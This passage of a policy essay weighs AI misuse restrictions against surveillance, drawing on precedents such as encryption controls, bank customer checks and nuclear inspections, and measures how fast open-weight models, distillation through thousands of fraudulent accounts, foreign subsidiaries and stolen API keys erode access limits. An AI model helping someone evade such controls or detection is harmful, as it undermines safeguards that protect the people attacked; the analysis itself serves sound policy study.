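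Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of stronger measures where they would stop, and whether they would accept restrictions on open-weight models, government approval for every release, or limits on researchers moving between countries. If supporters can't say, Kapoor and Narayanan think it reasonable to expect their demands to keep growing with AI's capabilities. Because AI won't be the last digital technology with dangerous uses, they fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build and publish, and would rather invest in resilience.

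Asking supporters of restrictions to state a limit is useful, but their failure to do so is weak evidence about what governments will do. A supporter might reasonably say that the limit depends on how dangerous the next models are. Much of what Kapoor and Narayanan predict is control over companies and researchers rather than monitoring of the public. But control over companies does involve monitoring the public once a government wants only some people to have access to hosted models, because that requires identity checks.

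In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Howard argues that licensing would fail because a model's weights are only numbers, which anyone who gets them through theft, bribery or blackmail can copy. A company or government with about $100 million could also train its own model. He argues that limits on computing power would fail too, because volunteers could link their home computers over the internet, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@home. He cites Yo Shavit, an AI policy expert, who wrote that complete enforcement would mean policing citizens' personal computers and called this "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard agrees, but thinks the controls couldn't work without such policing.

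Howard also expects ambitious people to seek authority in the few organisations with unrestricted models, and thinks a licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. He thinks such a system could be impossible to reverse. He would regulate risky uses of AI, such as those in medicine, and hold people liable for the harm they do with it.

Howard's prediction about home computers hasn't come true so far. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), reports that the largest decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that even this used specialised AI chips. He cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. For now, governments can therefore control frontier training without looking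 inside people's homes. Howard's point about copying is stronger, because a government that wanted to stop people running a model whose weights were already public would have to look for the copies.

Leicht, writing in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He describes "securitisation", in which the government gradually takes control of AI for national security reasons. Officials overreach, critics force them to retreat partway, and some of the restriction remains. Eventually, cloud companies would need permission to host a model, and developers would need permission to release one. His examples are the American restrictions of 2026. He thinks officials are reacting to one danger at a time rather than acting maliciously, and that many people are grateful somebody is acting. Once the relevant information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that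 only they know enough to decide.

Leicht disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the first premise. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite restrictions, and governments to demand more power as they try and fail to stop them. Leicht thinks strict restrictions could work, because AI depends on chips and data centres that governments can control. If restrictions did contain dangerous capabilities for several years, that would undermine Kapoor and Narayanan's version of the argument but make Leicht's more worrying. His remedies, which mostly aim to spread power, include keeping civilian agencies involved, strengthening evaluators outside the government, protecting whistleblowers and having Congress legislate soon. He expects them to reduce the danger only somewhat.

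### Which premises can evidence settle?

Most of the argument from necessity is empirical, but nobody can test its forecasts about weapons that haven't been invented. The premise about motives has better support. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Whether lesser measures would fail depends on the technology. Treaties and controls on materials have helped to limit nuclear weapons to nine states, but they would be useless against a weapon made from household goods. Evidence alone can't settle how much risk a society should accept before it monitors everyone, because that is a question about values.

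All four premises of the argument from escalation are predictions that evidence can support or undermine. We can measure how long restrictions hold and study how governments reacted when past restrictions failed. Kapoor and Narayanan give examples on both sides. The US government eventually gave up its restrictions on encryption, whereas terrorism with dynamite helped the FBI's surveillance grow.

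The third premise holds if a government responds to a leak by requiring identity checks for every hosted model, but not if it requires training data to be filtered.

The argument also needs all four premises to be true. If each independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. Someone can therefore think each premise is likely and still doubt the conclusion.

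### Alexander's defence of chip rules

Alexander wrote his essay to defend "Plan A", which a group of forecasters recommended in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. He contributed some of its text. Under the plan, as he explains in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The main purpose is to slow the development of AI that might escape human control, but the same rules would limit who could build models that could be misused. Several critics called the plan Orwellian.

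In his reply, Alexander separates a regulation's direct harms from its indirect ones. If a government bans cocaine, the direct harm is that people who enjoy cocaine can't get it. The indirect harms include no-warning police raids, street searches and the growth of drug cartels. For Plan A, Alexander expects the direct harm to be a rise of perhaps a few percent in chip prices. He expects the indirect harms to be small, because inspectors would deal with a few factories, large buyers and data centres. A single H100, a powerful AI chip, costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't apply to anyone's current laptop. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) supports the practical side of this, explaining that large-scale AI development needs so much physical equipment that the equipment is easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

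Alexander compares Plan A with American rules on controlled substances, such as the anxiety drug Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections. He says doctors and patients find the system very annoying, but it hasn't turned the country into a dystopia. He guesses that the plan would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in regulatory burden.

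He then lists requirements that, by his account, the Trump administration introduced in January 2026. Chipmakers had to:

- check their customers' identities, as banks do;
- prove that those customers check the identities of their own customers;
- certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of any AI trained on the chips without informing the US government;
- certify the physical security of their customers' customers;
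- send chips to an independent laboratory, which confirms that they aren't more powerful than reported.

Alexander follows chip news a little but doesn't remember hearing about these rules at the time. As far as he knows, none of Plan A's critics had objected to them. Banks also monitor ordinary payments, and he finds it odd to accept that but call data centre inspections a surveillance state.

Critics have a good answer to the comparison with medicines. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors across the state can see, so the system does record what individual people take. The same federal law, the Controlled Substances Act, covers both Xanax and cocaine, and enforcement is much harsher for cocaine largely because so many people buy it illegally. Advanced chips have few buyers, who are easy to identify. Models without guardrails are more like cocaine, since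 people already download them millions of times a month. Alexander's reply is therefore convincing about chips but less so about models that anyone can copy.

Plan A would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander accepts that this would restrict freedom, but says it involves no surveillance, because nobody would search people's computers for old models. That holds as long as every capable developer obeys. If one published a dangerous model anyway, governments would have to choose between tolerating the copies and searching for them.

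Plan A would require companies to publish their research so that others could catch up, but he also concedes that a less idealistic government might pass the ban on open-weight models without this requirement. This helps his critics, because a government could likewise drop the plan's promise of "zero data retention" in consumer AI and keep its access to the data centres.

The greatest difficulty is that training gets cheaper. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that inspections would stop working once a few scattered supercomputers were enough to train dangerous AI. Stopping training from getting cheaper might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions", so the plan is to finish within a few decades instead. If the world were on course to make about twice as much consumer hardware as now, the plan might include capping production or redesigning phones and laptops so that they couldn't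 train AI. One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected strongly to having such controls on their own computer. The reader agreed that surveillance was already widespread, but saw this as a reason to oppose more of it.

The January rules also fit the argument from escalation. Alexander himself says that they went a substantial part of the way towards Plan A and that hardly anyone noticed.

### Do governments already have enough power?

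Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want to ban research towards AI smarter than humans. The ban would apply to governments as well as companies, and its aim is much broader than preventing misuse. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, they reply that states already have the power to ban dangerous technologies and have used it against chemical weapons. Nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism, and they see no reason why one more ban would.

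Their argument depends on acting early. Cutting-edge AI currently needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they think a ban could be no more invasive for ordinary people than controls on nuclear weapons. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development in ten years, so they would stop those improvements too.

Critics argue that a legal power to ban something doesn't provide the information needed to enforce the ban. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear controls have required an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even with uranium as a bottleneck. Algorithms are harder to control than uranium because researchers can work them out on paper and send them to each other. To stop algorithms from improving, a government would have to watch researchers as well as data centres. A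 ban on new research would also do little to prevent misuse of models that people already have.

### Would a catastrophe bring harsher surveillance?

Supporters of early limits can also argue that such limits protect freedom in the long run. Bostrom suggests that a careful surveillance project, begun in a calm period, might pre-empt a more dangerous one that a government would start in a crisis. He thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

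Critics of restrictions share some of this fear. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments which neglect resilience now may have to take extraordinary action later. Leicht argues for passing a law on AI before a crisis, citing the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which strengthened the executive.

Early monitoring reduces the expected loss of freedom only if the freedom it takes away is less than the loss from surveillance after a catastrophe, multiplied by the amount by which monitoring lowers the probability of a catastrophe. For example, if it lowers the probability from 20% to 15%, surveillance after a catastrophe would have to take away more than 20 times as much freedom as the early monitoring. This calculation leaves out the lives saved, which may be a much stronger reason to act. If Moussouris is right that restrictions do nothing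 to impede attackers, they don't lower the probability at all, and this defence of them fails however harsh the later surveillance might be.

The critics' strongest answer is that early monitoring may also increase C. If a catastrophe happened despite the monitoring, a frightened government would have a working system to expand instead of building one. This is less of a problem for measures that collect nothing about users, because they don't create a monitoring system that the government could expand.

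## What happened when earlier technologies were restricted?

Governments restricted encryption, bank accounts, certain chemicals and nuclear material long before AI, and each case has decades of evidence about whether restrictions prevent misuse and whether they expand state surveillance. People on each side of the AI debate tend to cite the precedents that suit them. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, use encryption and nuclear weapons to argue against strong restrictions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025), de Mello Barreto's commentary for LawAI, offers American bank law as a model for monitoring AI. Restrictions that worked quietly, or that governments quietly dropped, get less attention, so these cases can show how restrictions succeed or fail but not how often.

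### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. Such a key has about a trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used a network of workstations to find the right one in three and a half hours.

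The US government restricted encryption to stop criminals and foreign powers from hiding their messages, so the restriction was meant to preserve surveillance from the start. In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys, so that police with a court order could listen in. Using the chip was voluntary, and few people outside the government wanted it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while disabling police access.

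U.S. export controls on encryption did not keep it in the country because software is easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for about three years without charging him. By 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Foreign criminals could buy those products, and American companies lost sales.

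Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the government's retreat on encryption export limits to court rulings and executive action. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that encryption source code was a form of speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the administration let companies export most retail encryption products after a single review.

There is little sign that the export controls on encryption had prevented much harm. In 2000, the first year US courts reported how often encryption hampered wiretaps, investigators encountered it in 22 wiretaps and could still read the messages in every case. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys that the controls had required for exported software, which let attackers break connections that should have been secure.

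The US government gave up its restriction on encryption but still sought access to communications, and state monitoring grew by other routes. A 1994 law made telephone companies build their networks so that police could tap them, and regulators extended it to broadband providers in 2005. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption.

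### Bank customer checks

The closest precedent for identity checks on AI accounts is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. It made American banks keep records of their customers and transactions and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress wanted evidence against organised crime, insider trading and people who hid money in foreign accounts. Banks and civil liberties groups sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the system.

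*Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes what followed as a "largely one-way ratchet", which is the pattern the argument from escalation predicts. People split their deposits to stay under $10,000, so Congress banned the practice in 1986. Money moved from banks to less regulated businesses, so Congress tightened the rules for those too in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the PATRIOT Act extended the rules to terrorist financing and imposed customer checks that banks had long resisted. The Treasury later made banks identify the people who own their business customers.

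Banks and other firms must also report activity that looks suspicious. They filed just over 60,000 of these reports in 1996, according to Judge and Kashyap. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the latest annual figure as 4.8 million, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. The comparison is approximate because FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, has a higher count for 2022 than Judge and Kashyap do. Some of the growth reflects more fraud and better detection, and some may come from banks reporting too much to protect themselves. Police, regulators and security agencies searched the data more than 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, and 464 agencies have access to FinCEN's search tool.

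The cash reports multiplied partly because the law's $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) estimates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Police used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023, and the rest are mostly records of people nobody was investigating.

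#### Did the checks reduce crime?

Critics of anti-money-laundering controls usually point out that the authorities seize only a tiny share of criminal money. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate of 0.2% worldwide. In the European Union, the authorities froze 2.2% of estimated criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and confiscated 1.1%, according to figures from the police agency Europol in Statewatch's *Crime pays well says Europol report* (2016). Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion* quotes a later EU estimate of between 2.2% and 4.4%. Ronald Pol, in *Anti-money laundering* (2020), concludes that the controls affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover. According to his underlying figures, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering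 Fraud* (2021), the authorities intercept about $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, at a cost to businesses of more than $300 billion.

These percentages are a poor measure of success. Nobody knows how much criminal money exists, and Judge and Kashyap point out that a system that deterred most crime would seize very little. Pol's cost comparison also doesn't count the crimes that the controls prevented or helped to solve.

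The amount criminals pay to avoid banks may be more informative. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money, cites Dutch police investigations in which smuggling cash from the Netherlands to Colombia cost 10% to 15% of its value. Traffickers would be unlikely to pay that if they could deposit the money. But Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, a peer-reviewed assessment of the global system, find no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. Both findings could be true if the controls impose a cost on criminals that hasn't risen as the system has grown. In that case, the later expansions achieved little by this measure.

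Nazzari and Reuter do find that the system helps police enforce the law against criminal enterprises. In the 2025 fiscal year, 88.6% of the cases opened by the US tax agency's criminal investigators had at least one report about the main subject. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a report, so the data seems to be more useful for investigating known suspects than for finding new ones. The FBI could link 38.8% of its active investigations into complex financial crime to the reports, but only 15.1% of those into international terrorism. A link doesn't show that investigators needed the report. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) said it was unknown how useful the reports were to investigators. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that police agencies still largely didn't record how the reports affected their cases.

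#### What else did governments use the checks for?

The bank system is a strong example of function creep, the use of a power or data for purposes beyond the one that justified it. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act because of terrorism, although its provisions on sharing bank information also covered money laundering. One provision lets police ask banks across the country about named suspects, and 58 of the 1,065 requests in the 2025 fiscal year concerned terrorism. Another lets banks share information with each other. Banks mentioned this provision in more than 65,000 suspicious-activity reports that year, about 80 of which related to terrorism.

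Some new uses have wide support, such as when banks used the same systems to find Russian oligarchs' assets after the invasion of Ukraine. Judge and Kashyap think this probably made the sanctions faster and more effective. Other uses are harder to defend. Research by the law professor Tino Cuéllar, which Judge and Kashyap cite, found that prosecutors in the 1990s often added money-laundering charges to minor drug cases, which lengthened sentences substantially.

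In May 2026 President Trump turned the system towards immigration. The White House's executive order *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026) directed the Treasury to warn banks about customers without permission to work, and called for rules letting banks ask about immigration status when other signs of risk justified it. In June the Treasury let banks share information in real time and for more reasons. AP's *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that the new warning signs include a type of tax number that undocumented immigrants use disproportionately.

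FinCEN proposed a rule on 17 November that would confirm banks' power to ask about the immigration status of people who own their business customers. Banks would also have to stop accepting that tax number in place of a Social Security number. The administration presents these measures as a way to stop fraud, and the order didn't require banks to collect citizenship information. But the law firm WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) warns banks that Congress or a future administration may examine whether they gave information to immigration enforcement. Checks that Congress created to trace criminal money can now also help reveal who may lack permission to live or work in the country.

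Governments sometimes stop requiring some of this information. In 2021 Congress ordered FinCEN to build a database of who owns American companies, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting. The November proposal would also end the requirement to identify a business's owners again each time it opens another account. Neither change reverses the growth in suspicious-activity reports.

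### Chemicals for drugs and explosives

American methamphetamine producers long relied on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, ingredients in cold and asthma medicines. Congress restricted bulk ephedrine from 1989 but exempted tablets, so producers bought tablets. In 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationally.

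The economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the effect in *The War on Drugs* (2009). The price of methamphetamine tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions halved. But as producers found other suppliers, the price returned to its original level within four months, and purity and admissions came close to their old levels within eighteen. Property and violent crime didn't fall substantially at any point.

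Later restrictions applied to ordinary customers. A law that Congress passed in 2006, as part of a renewal of the PATRIOT Act, requires anyone buying a medicine that contains pseudoephedrine to show photo identification and sign a logbook. Many states now use an electronic system that records purchases across pharmacies and gives police access. In a 2014 study of earlier state laws, Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg found that such limits cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% but didn't measurably change consumption. Fewer laboratories still meant fewer fires and poisonings. Mexican traffickers could supply much of the market by then, so these laws faced different conditions from the earlier closure of two suppliers. Even so, that closure affected drug use far more than recording customers' names did.

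There is much less evidence on explosives, partly because bombings are too rare for this kind of before-and-after comparison. The European Union requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of certain ingredients within 24 hours. Anders Breivik got round Norway's controls before his 2011 attack by registering a farm, which gave him a legitimate reason to buy fertiliser. Someone could similarly try to use a fake company to get access to an AI model for security professionals.

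Officials have also tried to restrict information about explosives. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions online. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

### Nuclear material

Nuclear controls have worked better, mainly because a bomb requires material that is difficult to produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Making either requires large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, so inspectors can concentrate on them and measure what goes in and out.

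In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Many countries may never have wanted the bomb, or may have relied on an ally's weapons instead. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to allow for such differences in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a statistical study of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found that joining the treaty made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

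Nuclear controls also failed at times. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite regular inspections. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency responded with a stricter agreement for states to sign, which gave inspectors more information and access to more sites. This fits the argument that failed restrictions lead to more monitoring, but the agency mostly monitored governments and nuclear facilities.

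Inspections cost the agency roughly €150 million a year, which is small compared with other costs of nonproliferation. The United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq partly with the false claim that the country had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspections were also sometimes used for other purposes. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

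### Conditions that separate the outcomes

| Case | Scarce physical input? | Suppliers | Who gets monitored | Effect on harm | Growth of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | No, and copies cost almost nothing | Many, in many countries | Exporters | Little evidence of any | Grew through other laws and secret programmes |
| Bank checks | No, because criminals can use cash and other channels | Thousands of banks and other firms | Every customer | Helps investigations, but effect on crime unknown | Very large, with several new purposes |
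| Methamphetamine ingredients, 1995 | Yes, but replaceable | Two dominant companies | Suppliers | Large, but mostly gone within 18 months | Little at first |
| Methamphetamine ingredients, from 2004 | Yes, but replaceable | Pharmacies, then foreign traffickers | Every buyer | Fewer laboratories, with no clear fall in use | Purchase records open to police |
| Nuclear material | Yes, with no substitute | Few, with large facilities | States and facilities | Probably large and lasting | Mostly confined to nuclear sites |

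Which of these conditions apply to AI depends on the stage. Frontier training depends on chips from a few manufacturers, so restrictions on it can resemble nuclear controls. But every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas people can simply copy published weights, so preventing that is more like stopping the spread of PGP. Screening orders for custom DNA is closer to the chemical cases.

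Hosted AI models are most like banks. A few companies serve enormous numbers of customers and already hold records about them, so a government can reach all those customers by regulating the companies. Applying a rule to producers therefore doesn't always protect users from surveillance. A nuclear plant can comply with regulations by accounting for its uranium, but banks comply with the Bank Secrecy Act by examining their customers.

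de Mello Barreto knows that bank law isn't a perfect model and suggests additional safeguards. Software would look only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would delete records after a set period unless a warrant preserved them, and police couldn't use the data for any other purpose. The last safeguard is aimed directly at function creep, but a later Congress could repeal it. American politicians extended the bank system to drugs, terrorism and immigration one at a time, and each extension needed only enough support for that one purpose.

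## How long do restrictions keep a capability from the people they target?

Closing two suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients in 1995 raised the drug's price for only about four months. Restrictions on AI also delay access to a capability, and researchers have begun to measure for how long. The length of the delay matters for both claims, because a restriction that holds for a year gives defenders a year to prepare, while one that fails within days may prompt a government to try something stricter.

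People excluded by a restriction can wait for someone to publish an open-weight model with the same ability, open accounts under false names, buy access through a company in another country, steal a customer's credentials, or bypass the safeguards on a publicly available model. An attacker needs only one of these routes, so the restriction holds against them only for as long as the quickest route available to them takes.

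### Open-weight models catching up

Even if a company vets everyone who uses its model, another company can publish an equally capable one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long that takes for computer hacking capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with earlier closed models.

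On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind and because a model with the hacking skill may still get stuck if it plans poorly over long tasks.

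The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, while its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In April 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, lagged by about eight months overall.

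The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models lagged the world's best models in general ability by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better, and counted the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the data. Its test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

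The lag may be longer than six months, because developers often tune their models to do well on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had not published. Epoch AI also can't score models that companies haven't released.

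The newest estimate for hacking, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months. It dates from October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. AISI's figures suggest that the gap has narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's average gap for general ability rose slightly, from three months to four.

These figures show how quickly open-weight models matched past models, but they could take longer next time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make the same jumps. In June, Uren (2026) argued in a cybersecurity newsletter that open-weight progress had already made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

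A test the following month suggests that this was premature. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI shortly before the planned release of its weights. The testers gave it 41 known vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the most capable models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41. However, Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models.

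An open-weight model can be dangerous even if it is less capable than frontier models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights for two weeks in August to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, but anyone with a copy of the weights can still remove those safeguards.

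The capability also tends to become cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. The largest open-weight models still need far more equipment than a home computer. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

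Restrictions cause only part of the lag. Even if Anthropic sold Mythos to everyone, other developers would still need time to train a comparable model. Withholding the weights prevents the capability from becoming public on the first day, and developers control access to try to stop competitors from copying it.

### False accounts and distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but competitors can also use it to copy a model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, which it does not sell in China. According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

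The companies got in through proxy services, which resell access to Claude from large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The ban on Chinese customers therefore delayed a well-organised company's access to a new model by about a day.

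Anthropic responded with better detection systems, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and tightened verification for the types of account that the networks exploited most. The activity it detected then grew. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, over nine times the total for all three companies in February. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same months, made through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

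Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, but other evidence supports the general pattern. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, including Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (small units of text) from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. They also documented attempts to switch routes automatically after a provider blocked one, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security.

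It is much less clear how many months distillation saves. CyberScoop reports that the agencies describe it as the core of the companies' development strategy, and Anthropic says that the companies' progress depends on it "in significant part", but neither description includes an estimate of the time saved. A company that collects millions of answers still needs chips and skilled staff to train a model on them.

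Kimi K3 shows how hard the effect is to isolate. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, but Fable first went on sale only five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, and Anthropic suspended it for part of that time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at developing attacks. One possible reason is that Fable's filters block many requests about hacking, so anyone distilling the model would get few useful answers on that subject. If this is right, filters can slow the spread of a dangerous skill even when they don't prevent distillation.

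Vetting a small number of partners may also work better than policing millions of accounts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic had identified distillation campaigns from seven Chinese companies by September. All of the campaigns targeted models on general sale, and none targeted Mythos.

### Country limits

Some companies in restricted countries can buy access legally, so they don't need false accounts. A July 2026 analysis from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The US Defense Department lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military. That list mainly restricts the department's own purchases, and export rules at the time did not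 stop American companies from selling AI services to the subsidiaries.

In these cases the restriction caused no delay. How much a restriction hinders a Chinese company depends on the supplier. Anthropic refuses to serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can enforce its rules, but in June it suspended customers connected to Alibaba over suspected distillation. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong but forbids distillation. If one supplier turns a buyer away, the buyer can try another with a similar model.

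The Atlantic Council compares this with the trade in spyware, software that secretly monitors someone's phone or computer. Its study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 found that sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls. For example, when Israel restricted exports by the spyware company QuaDream, the company reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel.

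The Atlantic Council wants governments to close the gap by requiring AI resellers and business customers to disclose who owns them. It also wants export policy to track the officers and owners of restricted companies when they move to new firms. These proposals might well make country limits last longer, but they closely fit the argument from escalation, because they respond to the failure of a rule about a few named companies by collecting information about many more companies and about individual people.

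### Stolen access and weaker models

Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes break-ins by people it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In several break-ins, the attackers stole the keys that businesses use to connect their software to AI models. One attacker used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

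The same document describes a group whose methods resemble those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage operation. The group used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its system could detect when security products recognised its malicious software, and then rewrite the software until they no longer recognised it.

The hackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are on general sale. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse it found of either was one case of distillation. This is some evidence that stronger filters and limited release work. However, Fable was available for less than three months of the period, and Anthropic can't count misuse it didn't detect. The attackers may also have had little reason to look for a stronger model, since they were able to steal hundreds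 of gigabytes of data with the ones they had.

### Have safeguards become harder to defeat?

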